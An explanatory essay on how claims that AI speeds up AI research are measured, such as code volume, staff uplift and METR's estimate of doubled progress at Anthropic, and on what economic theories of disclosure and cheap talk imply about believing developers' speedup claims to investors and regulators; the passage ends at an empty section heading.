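# Can AI developers' claims of faster research be believed? Verifiability, cheap talk and puffery

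## What does it mean to say that AI is speeding up AI research?

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, now use those models to help build the next ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into four activities: finding and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (which takes in much of the coding), running them on large numbers of chips, and analysing the results. AI helps with all four, though unevenly. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, researchers gave coding agents more work of every kind between January and August 2026, yet high-level planning remained a sliver of what the agents produced, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). (A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, sometimes for hours at a time.)

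If models take over enough of this work, each generation could speed up the development of the next, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. The key measure is research acceleration, which is how many times faster a developer's research goes than it would, or did, without AI help. Nobody can measure this directly, because no developer runs a second copy of itself without AI. People quote indirect measures instead, and in the autumn of 2026 those for one company differed widely.

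*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, from the share prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models at about double the earlier pace (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), which AP (2026) reported the same day. These figures can all be correct because the first measures code output, the second how much faster staff think they work, and the third how fast the models are improving.

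### Five things a speedup can be

The simplest is the time saved on a single task. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the one debugging flag responsible in about two hours, where Anthropic would normally expect two to three days of work. Gains like that do not carry over to a whole job. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other half alone: 100 hours shrink to 55, a speedup of 1.8. OpenAI expects something of the kind, with the least automatable tasks taking up more and more of researchers' effort until they become the bottleneck. There is selection too, since a developer is likelier to publish the afternoon when two days became two hours than the afternoon an agent wasted. (Anthropic's article also contains a speedup of 52 times, which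 is something else again: the factor by which Claude made a small training program run faster.)

Output per person is a broader measure than time saved, and the factor by which AI raises it is called uplift. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Output can rise even when people save little time. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of task but getting considerably more done. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done, which makes uplift a less reliable measure. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years. Anthropic gained four years of engineering only if it would otherwise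 have spent four years on those errors, which seems unlikely. The research group Epoch AI has the same difficulty, despite using a more careful method. It asks three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the changes that contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The estimate includes those hours even if nobody would have paid an engineer to do the work.

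Another measure is the volume of code, which is where the 45 comes from. A count of lines doesn't show whether the code is good, whether anyone needed it, or whether it replaces code written the week before. When Anthropic's figure was eight, the company itself called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The size of the overstatement is hard to know, but a hint comes from outside the AI companies. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), a blog post, relays a finding by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that AI use raises the number of lines of code more than tenfold but has a much smaller effect on the number of software releases. Even a new release may not add a useful new feature.

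AI's effect on effective research labour is how much faster the researchers would have to think, read and type, without AI, for the company's research to advance at its present rate on the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pictures a time bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Ten times as many researchers would be worth less than that, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. People probably have effective research labour in mind when they talk about AI doing the research. It leaves out the chips, though, and it has to be inferred because no log records it.

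The last meaning is that the models themselves are improving faster, which is the source of the other two. To compare models, researchers often convert capability into "effective compute". *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase computing to match the newer model using only the older model's algorithms. METR's public evidence uses a related measure, AECI, which is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate ranges widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times the rate of improvement between March 2024 and October 2025.

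Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding up the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The new way of training them looks like a better explanation for the speedup than AI doing the research. More chips or more staff could have a similar effect.

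### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A speedup factor means very different things depending on which quantity it describes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's figures, that AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by 1.7, and call this a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Linch (2026) illustrates the difference in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* with the atomic bomb, which would still have taken more than half as long to build if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version, put numbers on the idea the day after METR published.

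Cotra divides progress into growth in training compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency, whose product is effective compute. AI researchers directly improve only the efficiency. In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic gains. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms accounted for two thirds of normal progress instead of half, their pace would have to increase by a factor of 2.5. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of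 it are uncertain.

Labour is in turn only one ingredient of better algorithms. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. To relate the ingredients Cotra borrows the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for output that depends on two inputs:

rate of algorithmic progress = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here L is effective research labour, K is the computing available for experiments, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much labour matters. If the two matter equally, a is one half, and the rate is the square root of L times the square root of K. If K stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. This is why doubling overall progress takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

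Progress also gets harder with time, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Before AI contributed much, developers kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. At double the pace, they use up the easy ideas faster, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold that pace. Cotra guesses that after some months the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold, but she stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

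The answer depends mostly on the assumptions. If labour's weight is one third instead of one half, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. With a weight of two thirds, it shrinks to roughly 3 to 5. The choice of formula matters even more than the weight. Under Cobb-Douglas, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If labour and chips were instead like drivers and lorries, where a second driver adds nothing without a second lorry, no amount of labour would double the rate, and something else would have to explain METR's finding. Chan and colleagues list computing bottlenecks among the factors that could dampen an acceleration, and OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The calculation also depends on METR's figure of two and on its judgment that AI is the main reason for it.

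Still, the calculation is useful in reverse, from labour to overall progress. With equal weights at both steps, and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, 12 times the labour gives about 3.5 times the algorithmic progress and 2.2 times the overall progress. The staff's estimate of 12 times the labour is therefore consistent with METR's estimate of twice the overall progress. If the code count's 45 were also a measure of labour, overall progress would be nearly 4 times as fast, which is outside METR's range, so the code count probably doesn't measure labour. Cotra remarks that her estimate of 10 lines up surprisingly well with what the staff report. It does, but changing one weight moves her estimate between 3 and 27, so it could have matched many other answers.

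### What an outsider could check

The economic theory of disclosure, which studies what people reveal when they know more than their audience, depends on a distinction between hard and soft information. People can prove hard information, such as a bank balance, to an outsider, but they can only state soft information, such as a feeling of confidence. Most figures about research acceleration combine a hard part, which a developer could let outsiders inspect, with a soft part, which it could not prove even if it wanted to.

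| Quantity | What the developer could prove | What stays soft |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | How long the task took with AI | How long it would have taken without AI, unless someone ran a trial |
| Output per person | What staff answered in a poll, or what they produced | What they would have produced without AI |
| Volume of code | The count, from code histories | Whether the code was worth writing |
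| Effective research labour | Hardly anything | The figure itself, which depends on a model and its weights |
| Pace at which models improve | Benchmark scores, to anyone who can run the models | Why the pace changed |

Of the five, volume of code is the easiest to verify and effective research labour is the hardest. Unfortunately, labour is much closer to what people want to know. Even a claim that can be verified may not have been. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not specify what it counts as a contribution of code, so readers of the prospectus have a precise number without a definition of what it measures.

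A developer can sometimes make a figure easier to verify by giving something up. Among the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose is a randomised trial comparing people working with and without AI. An outsider could then verify the time saved, but some researchers would have to work without their tools. Verifying the pace of improvement can require disclosure instead. Anyone can test a released model, but the models that do the most research inside a developer are often unreleased, and the developer would have to show them to someone to prove its claim. METR did see Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

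### Who is listening

Investors are the audience with the most money at stake. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. The cover carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has not judged whether the document is accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan in the filing as recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. On that reading, investors would be paying largely for the speed of Anthropic's research.

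A large number should also appeal to recruits, who would like to work where the tools are best. A developer therefore has reason to exaggerate its speedup, but it is also talking to audiences that give it reason to play the speedup down. Rivals can learn from the evidence which methods work. Regulators may respond to a large number with rules, and OpenAI has argued that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest giving some figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. As for the public, METR's estimate was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and called for developers to pause or slow down.

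Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI. That rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has actually seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff, more chips or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing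 trend would probably bring still more acceleration.

The threshold concerns the pace at which models improve, not the other four quantities. Anthropic adds in a footnote that doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. In the July revision, Anthropic also resolved an ambiguity in the words "would, or did". If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, then progress is twice as fast as it would have been but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a case does not count.

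Development can continue after the threshold is met, but the models concerned become "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, and the company must then obtain an outside review of any risk report on them that it has heavily redacted. It has also promised to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Because of these burdens, it matters whether the company puts its speedup above or below twofold.

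Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the private version expressed less confidence in this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The words "observe or expect" permit this, so whether a developer has crossed its own threshold can depend on a forecast, which is very hard to verify.

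## When does a company's silence give it away?

A developer can choose not to publish any figure or forecast for its research acceleration, and outsiders then have to decide what to make of that. Two papers from 1981 showed that, under certain conditions, outsiders can infer nearly everything from silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a monopolist who knows how good its product is and chooses how much of the truth to tell. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has data about the goods and can withhold any of it but cannot falsify it. In both models, buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the seller ends up revealing everything that matters to them, a result economists call unraveling.

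Grossman gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller has counted them and cannot lie. If the label is blank, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". A label reading "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The seller can foresee this and may as well write the true number. Grossman chose the case most favourable to secrecy, a single seller whose customers will never come back, and even there the seller gains nothing by hiding the number.

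### Five developers

Suppose five developers have research accelerations of 1.0, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.0. Readers know these figures but not which developer has which, and they consider each figure equally likely for any developer. Each developer wants readers to think it is as fast as possible, and each can prove its figure without effort or expense, though no real developer could. If all five keep quiet, readers' best guess for each is the average, 1.5.

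That guess is too low for the developers at 1.75 and 2.0, so they publish. Readers now know that a silent developer is at 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5, so their guess falls to 1.25. The developer at 1.5 is then better off publishing too, which lowers the guess again.

| Round | Developers still silent | Readers' guess about a silent developer | Who then publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 1.5 | 1.75 and 2.0 |
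| 2 | 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Nobody else has anything to gain |

The rounds are steps in an argument, and no time has to pass between them. Everyone can work through the table in advance, so the four faster developers publish immediately. Readers put the slowest developer at 1.0 whether or not it publishes, so its choice makes no difference.

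If the five figures were not equally likely, the guesses in the middle of the table would change but the last row would not. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, explains why. A company with the best figure can always do better by proving it than by letting readers confuse it with companies whose figures are worse, so it discloses. The company with the second-best figure is then the best of those still silent, and the same reasoning applies to it and on down the list.

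### What the argument needs

A developer's silence gives away a poor result only if the developer could prove its figure without expense or harm to itself, and readers know it has the figure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists the two standard exceptions, disclosure costs and doubt about whether the sender has the information. In either case, a developer may stay silent for another reason, for instance because the proof would help its rivals or because it never measured its speedup.

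Readers also have to be sceptical. Milgrom's game has another stable outcome, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom reasonably dismisses it because a real buyer would not ignore precise information. But the buyer in the model can also check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can always detect when something is missing. Real readers cannot do this, because a developer may have thousands of internal measurements and outsiders do not know what most of them are.

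The argument that silence gives a company away also assumes that every improvement in readers' opinion is worth something to the developer. Lipman considers readers who can only accept or reject. For example, an investor might put in a fixed sum if the expected speedup is at least 1.4, and otherwise nothing. If all five developers keep quiet, the investor expects 1.5 and invests. The developer at 2.0 could prove its figure, but it has no reason to do so because it would get the same money. Full disclosure is also possible if the investor treats silence as a sign of less than 1.4, and the theory does not settle which outcome will occur. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies the general case of a reader with only a few possible actions, such as a policymaker choosing among a few policies. On this account, silence should be more revealing when the audience is a stock market, where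 the price can respond to small changes of opinion, than when it is a government deciding whether to regulate.

Finally, everyone has to agree on whether a higher figure is good or bad news. This assumption seems safe for apples, but it may be the weakest one for AI developers, because a figure that pleases investors may alarm regulators.

### Taking away the proof

If the five developers can claim anything but prove nothing, the developer at 1.0 can announce 2.0 as easily as the developer at 2.0 can. Readers learn nothing from the announcement, and their estimate stays at 1.5. The first row of the table therefore no longer applies. The fastest developer can't visibly separate itself from the silent group, so the group's average never falls and the developer at 1.5 never comes under pressure to publish. A developer that says nothing looks no worse than one that makes a claim.

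Grossman illustrates this limit with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A patient cannot easily verify this, mainly because "best" is too vague. The doctor's contributions to the study of ulcers would be better evidence, but a patient might need four years of medical school to understand them. Claims about research acceleration have both problems. "Faster" can refer to several quantities, and much of the evidence would mean little to anyone who has not trained a frontier model.

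When sellers cannot prove their quality, Grossman suggests that they offer a warranty. A lawyer, for example, could charge $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one, so the client only has to observe who won. In Grossman's model, sellers of every quality end up offering a full warranty, because buyers would see anything less as an attempt to mislead them. Buyers never learn which sellers are good, but the warranty protects them either way. It is hard to see how a developer could offer one for research acceleration, because a warranty needs an event that both sides can observe, and nobody can observe the same developer working without AI.

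So the unraveling argument applies to only some silences. Readers can conclude little from a developer's failure to publish its effective research labour, because it could not prove the figure anyway. They can conclude more from a missing definition. Anthropic's prospectus does not define the code contributions it counts, though the company must know what they are and could say so in a sentence. Grossman's buyer would assume the least impressive definition that fits the words. That is probably too harsh, since whoever drafted the document may not have thought readers would care, but it is a better starting point than assuming the most impressive one.

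### Proving some things but not others

Most evidence lies between full proof and none. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) models this by letting the messages a person can send depend on the truth about that person. In Lipman's example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also choose not to play.

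*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) finds conditions under which people who can certify some statements before they deal with each other reveal all their private information. Lipman credits the paper with an especially useful kind of evidence, the truthful lower bound. A person with $20 can prove that they have at least $10 by putting $10 on the table, but they can never prove that they have no more hidden.

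When developers want to look fast, readers can work out each one's exact figure from the lower bound it proves. The developer at 2.0 proves "at least 2.0", and since nobody is faster, readers know its figure is 2.0. The developer at 1.75 proves "at least 1.75", and readers conclude that it is at 1.75, because a faster one would have proved more. The same reasoning applies to a developer that proves "at least 1.5", and to the apple box, where "at least six" meant six.

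Now suppose that all five want to look slow. The developer at 1.0 wants to prove "at most 1.0", but it can only prove "at least 1.0", which is true of all five. Readers therefore keep their estimate of 1.5 for every developer, including the one at 2.0. If developers could prove upper bounds instead, the slowest would publish first, then the next slowest, until readers took silence to mean 2.0.

This asymmetry matters because much of the evidence about AI consists of lower bounds. A benchmark score shows that a developer has a model at least that capable, but it doesn't rule out a better unreleased one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same difficulty as a common theme of earlier work, in which unraveling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that there is no more. Anthropic's August claim of a less than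 twofold speedup is an upper bound, and an outsider would need close to full access to establish it. A developer that exaggerates its speedup can expect people to ask for proof, but one that understates it can reasonably answer such a request by saying that nobody can prove a negative.

In practice readers may not know whether a developer would rather look fast or slow, and then even perfect proof is not enough to make silence informative. Suppose that at each of the five speeds, half of the developers want to look fast to impress investors and half want to look slow to avoid regulation, and readers cannot tell which are which. Suppose also that readers guess 1.5 for any developer that stays silent. Developers that want to look fast then publish if they are at 1.75 or 2.0, and those that want to look slow publish if they are at 1.0 or 1.25. The silent developers are those that want to look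 fast but are at 1.0 or 1.25, those that want to look slow but are at 1.75 or 2.0, and everyone at 1.5, who gain nothing by publishing. Their average speed is 1.5, so the guess is right and nobody has a reason to change. Six in ten developers stay silent even though proof is free, and readers' best guess about them is the same as it was before they stayed silent.

The developer can also be uncertain about what its audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) studies companies in this position and mentions two findings that fit badly with simple unraveling. Top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and middle-ranked schools are the most likely. The highest-rated restaurants do not disclose their hygiene ratings, though relatively good ones do so to stand out from the rest. A reader who applied the table mechanically would mistake some of the best schools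 and restaurants for the worst.

### Choosing what to show

A prospectus has room for only a few of a developer's measurements, and its readers have limited patience. Milgrom analysed a version of the sales game in which the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst of those reported. If a developer publishes its two best results out of ten, readers should assume that the other eight are no better than the lower of the two. This inference holds only if the results are comparable and readers know that there are ten.

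How a developer chooses which measure to report can also be informative. In an example that Lipman takes from Fishman and Hagerty, a product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller can prove only one. If the seller picks a good feature at random, the buyer learns only that at least one is good. But if the seller goes down a list the buyer knows and shows the first good feature, then a seller who shows the third feature reveals that the first two are bad. Developers could similarly agree on an order of preference for speedup measures, with the most meaningful first. If a company then reported only its code count, readers could infer that it probably had no good results on the measures ranked higher. At present each company chooses its own headline figure, so readers can infer very little from the choice.

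Adding a speaker with the opposite interest also gets more out of limited evidence. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that a decision-maker who hears from speakers with conflicting preferences can reach the truth even if the speakers can prove surprisingly little. Lipman gives the example of two lawyers arguing about damages. The first to speak wants the sum to be high. The second wants it low and can prove only that the damages do not equal some particular figure. The judge accepts the first lawyer's figure unless the second refutes it, in which case the judge accepts the second lawyer's figure. The first lawyer does best by telling the truth, because the second can refute any false figure and then name a low one.

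The arrangement fails if both speak at the same time, and it needs an opponent who can refute a false claim. Rivals and critics of AI developers have a motive to refute false claims but usually lack the evidence, because the developers hold the records.

### How people read silence

Real readers may be less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the chain of disclosure started but did not run to the end. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act,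 and on average those expectations were accurate.

In the example of the five developers, credulous readers can make silence worthwhile. Suppose that half of all readers ignore a developer's silence and keep guessing 1.5, while the other half reason correctly, and that each developer wants a high average guess. If the developers at 1.0 and 1.25 both stay silent, the sceptical half guess 1.125 and the average guess is about 1.31. That is higher than 1.25, so the second-slowest developer no longer wants to publish, though the developer at 1.5 still does. If only a fifth of readers are credulous, the average guess about the same two developers is 1.2, so the one at 1.25 publishes. Unraveling can therefore survive some credulity, but the slowest developer now gains by staying silent, whereas before it was indifferent.

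Investors may be harder to fool than people in a laboratory. Lipman describes work by Shin on companies whose managers receive proof of successes and failures over time and choose what to release. The managers announce every success at once and never announce a failure, so a quiet period is bad news and the share price falls. If news were released automatically, a quiet period would not affect the price. The two versions also differ in when a company's future price is most uncertain, and Shin found that the data better fit the version in which managers choose. This evidence is indirect, and it concerns news that eventually comes out, since everyone in the model ultimately learns the company's true value.

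Jin and colleagues put a similar condition on their own result. They found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". An investor who misjudges a quiet company finds out when its results arrive, but readers of speedup claims rarely get such feedback.

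## What can a claim that nobody can check still convey?

In the example of the five developers, readers learned nothing from claims without proof, because every developer wanted to look as fast as possible. Some developers may not want to look that fast, since claiming far too much could invite regulation, or embarrass them when their next model turns out to be ordinary. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows the truth and a reader who acts on what the sender says. In the standard version, the sender wants the reader to believe somewhat more than the truth, but not as much as possible. The sender's statement is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

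Crawford and Sobel found that such a sender can still convey information, but only coarsely. In any equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the sender in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

### A small wish to exaggerate

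Suppose a developer's research acceleration is between 1 and 3, and readers consider every value in that range equally likely. The developer wants them to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth, while readers want to be right. If readers believed exact figures, a developer at 1.5 would announce 1.6. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, so the developer would announce 1.7, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

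Coarse statements avoid this problem because they make it impossible to exaggerate by a small amount. Suppose the developer can only call its speedup slight, substantial or dramatic, and readers understand these words to mean 1 to 1.27, 1.27 to 1.93, and 1.93 to 3. Their best guesses are the midpoints, 1.13, 1.6 and 2.47. A developer whose speedup is 1.8 would like readers to believe 1.9. Saying "substantial" leads them to guess 0.3 less than the developer wants, while saying "dramatic" leads them to guess nearly 0.6 more, so the developer truthfully says "substantial".

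The ranges need particular widths for this to work. To find them, put the speedups on a scale from 0 to 1 and write b for the bias, which is the amount by which the developer wants to exaggerate. Here b is 0.05, because 0.1 is a twentieth of the distance from 1 to 3. Let a(0) = 0 be the bottom of the scale and a(1), a(2) and so on the upper ends of the ranges. A developer exactly on the boundary a(i) must be indifferent between the two statements that meet there, so the belief it wants, a(i) + b, has to lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, simplifies this condition to

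a(i+1) = 2a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b, and adding up the widths gives

a(i) = i·a(1) + 2i(i−1)b

With N ranges, the last boundary a(N) must equal 1, so the first range has a positive width only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the developer can make at most three different statements. The boundaries between the three ranges are 0.133 and 0.467, or 1.27 and 1.93 on the original scale.

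The highest claim is also the vaguest, since "dramatic" covers a range four times as wide as "slight". A developer whose speedup falls on the boundary between two claims would rather look faster. It avoids the higher claim only if that claim would make readers believe in a larger speedup than it wants them to, so the upper range has to be wide. A reader who hears "dramatic" therefore can't tell whether AI has doubled the developer's pace or tripled it.

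Even so, the three words more than halve readers' typical error, from 0.58 to 0.25. This error is the root-mean-square, which gives large misses extra weight. The table shows how this changes with the bias.

| How much the developer wants to exaggerate | Most statements possible | Boundaries between them | Readers' typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 | 1.05, 1.17, 1.38, 1.66, 2.03, 2.47 | 0.11 |
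| 0.1 | 3 | 1.27, 1.93 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | None | 0.58 |

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the sender can no longer use four distinct statements once b reaches 1/24, three once it reaches 1/12, or two once it reaches 1/4, at which point talk conveys nothing. In the example, 1/4 corresponds to an exaggeration of 0.5. Even if "slight" covered only a narrow range just above 1.0, readers would guess about 1.0 for it and about 2.0 for the alternative. A developer at the top of that range wants them to believe slightly more than 1.5, which is closer to 2.0 than to 1.0, so it prefers the higher statement, and the range covered by "slight" shrinks to nothing.

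These are the best outcomes, but worse ones are also stable. Readers can ignore everything the developer says, as in Milgrom's sales game. There can also be only two statements, one made by developers below 1.8 and the other by those above. Wolitzky describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for choosing between the outcomes. An outcome fails if the slowest developer would rather reveal that it is the slowest, if it could. With two statements, readers who hear the lower one guess 1.4. The slowest developer wants them to guess 1.1, so it would rather confess and bring their guess to 1.0, and the outcome fails. With three statements, readers who hear the lowest one guess 1.13, which is closer to 1.1 than 1.0 is, so the outcome passes.

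Even the developer would be better off if readers could trust exact figures. Its wish to exaggerate gains it nothing, because readers aren't fooled on average, and makes their guesses less accurate. In this model, the developer dislikes that inaccuracy as much as readers do.

### How biased is an AI developer?

Nobody outside a developer knows its bias b, and the developer may not know it either. *Truth and Deception* (2026) suggests one way to think about this bias. In its model, a sender who wants readers to have a high opinion, but dislikes leaving them with a belief different from its own, behaves like Crawford and Sobel's sender. The bias is inversely proportional to that dislike, so a developer that minded misleading people twice as much would want to exaggerate half as much.

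A company that uses its research to sell shares may be closer to the extreme case, where it always wants its audience to believe a higher figure. It would then be in the same position as the five developers, and nothing it said about a single quantity could convey any information.

Fear of regulation gives a developer a reason to look slower than it is. If it wants to look slower by 0.1, the example is reversed, with boundaries at 2.07 and 2.73. The lowest claim is now the vaguest, covering speedups from 1 to 2.07. If Anthropic wanted to look slow, its statement in August that its speedup was less than twofold would belong to this lowest range. If it wanted to look fast, the same statement would be more believable, because it went against the company's interest.

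### Comparing two things

A developer that always wants to look faster can still say something believable if it talks about more than one quantity. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who will buy at most one. The quality of each product and the value to the buyer of walking away are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller only wants a sale. If it says nothing, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from either product, and the chance of a sale is 1/2. If it says which product is better, the buyer expects 2/3 from that one and 1/3 from the other, and the chance of a sale rises to 2/3. The buyer can believe the seller because praising one product lowers the buyer's estimate of the other, and the seller gains nothing by lying, since naming the wrong product would also give a 2/3 chance of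 a sale.

Similarly, a developer could say that AI speeds up its coding more than its choice of research ideas. If readers had estimated both speedups at 2, they would raise their estimate for coding to 2.33 and lower their estimate for ideas to 1.67.

A plain ranking fails if the sender cares much more about one of the two. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gains four times as much when viewers take the first one seriously. If viewers believed plain rankings, the network would always put the first scandal on top. But viewers who know the network's interests can discount its emphasis on the first scandal. In the resulting equilibrium, viewers start with an estimate of 0.5 for each scandal. Playing up the first raises its estimate to only 0.56 and lowers the second's to 0.26. Playing up the second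 raises its estimate to 0.74 and lowers the first's to 0.44. Either way, the network's gain on one scandal equals its loss on the other (4 × 0.06 = 0.24), so it has no reason to mislead.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some believable comparison of this kind always exists, however lopsided the sender's interests, provided that readers know those interests and the interests do not depend on the truth. If the sender's gain is a weighted sum of the estimates, as the network's is, the sender can credibly reveal almost everything about several quantities except that weighted sum, which it would always exaggerate. A developer could therefore credibly describe which research activities AI helps with most, but not how much AI helps overall. OpenAI's observation that planning remained a very small share of its agents' output is more believable than a single large multiple for overall speedup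 would be, but less informative about the total.

Comparisons with rivals work differently, because a developer wants to raise its own standing and lower theirs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh discuss a political campaign with the same incentives. Any believable praise of its own candidate must also improve the public's view of the opponent, and any believable attack must lower the public's view of both. By this reasoning, "We are further ahead than our competitors" is not believable, but "The whole industry is moving faster than people think" could be, because it also improves the public's view of the competitors.

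This may not work as well outside the model. In equilibrium the sender is exactly indifferent between its statements, so Wolitzky objects that any small private preference for one reaction over another could decide what it says, in place of the truth. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che and colleagues, analyses another problem, which arises when an investor can walk away. An adviser and a decision-maker agree on which project is best, but the adviser is keener than the decision-maker to see one go ahead. Some recommendations do more to convince the decision-maker that acting is worthwhile, so the adviser is tempted to recommend a project that will win approval instead of the best one. A developer choosing which line of research to praise to investors would face the same temptation.

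Readers also may not know whether a developer wants to look fast or slow. In the previous section, this doubt made silence uninformative, even when providing proof was no burden. With cheap talk, the same doubt can help communication. Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite a result by Li and Madarász that when readers are unsure which way an expert is biased, revealing the direction always makes communication worse.

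### When exaggeration has a price

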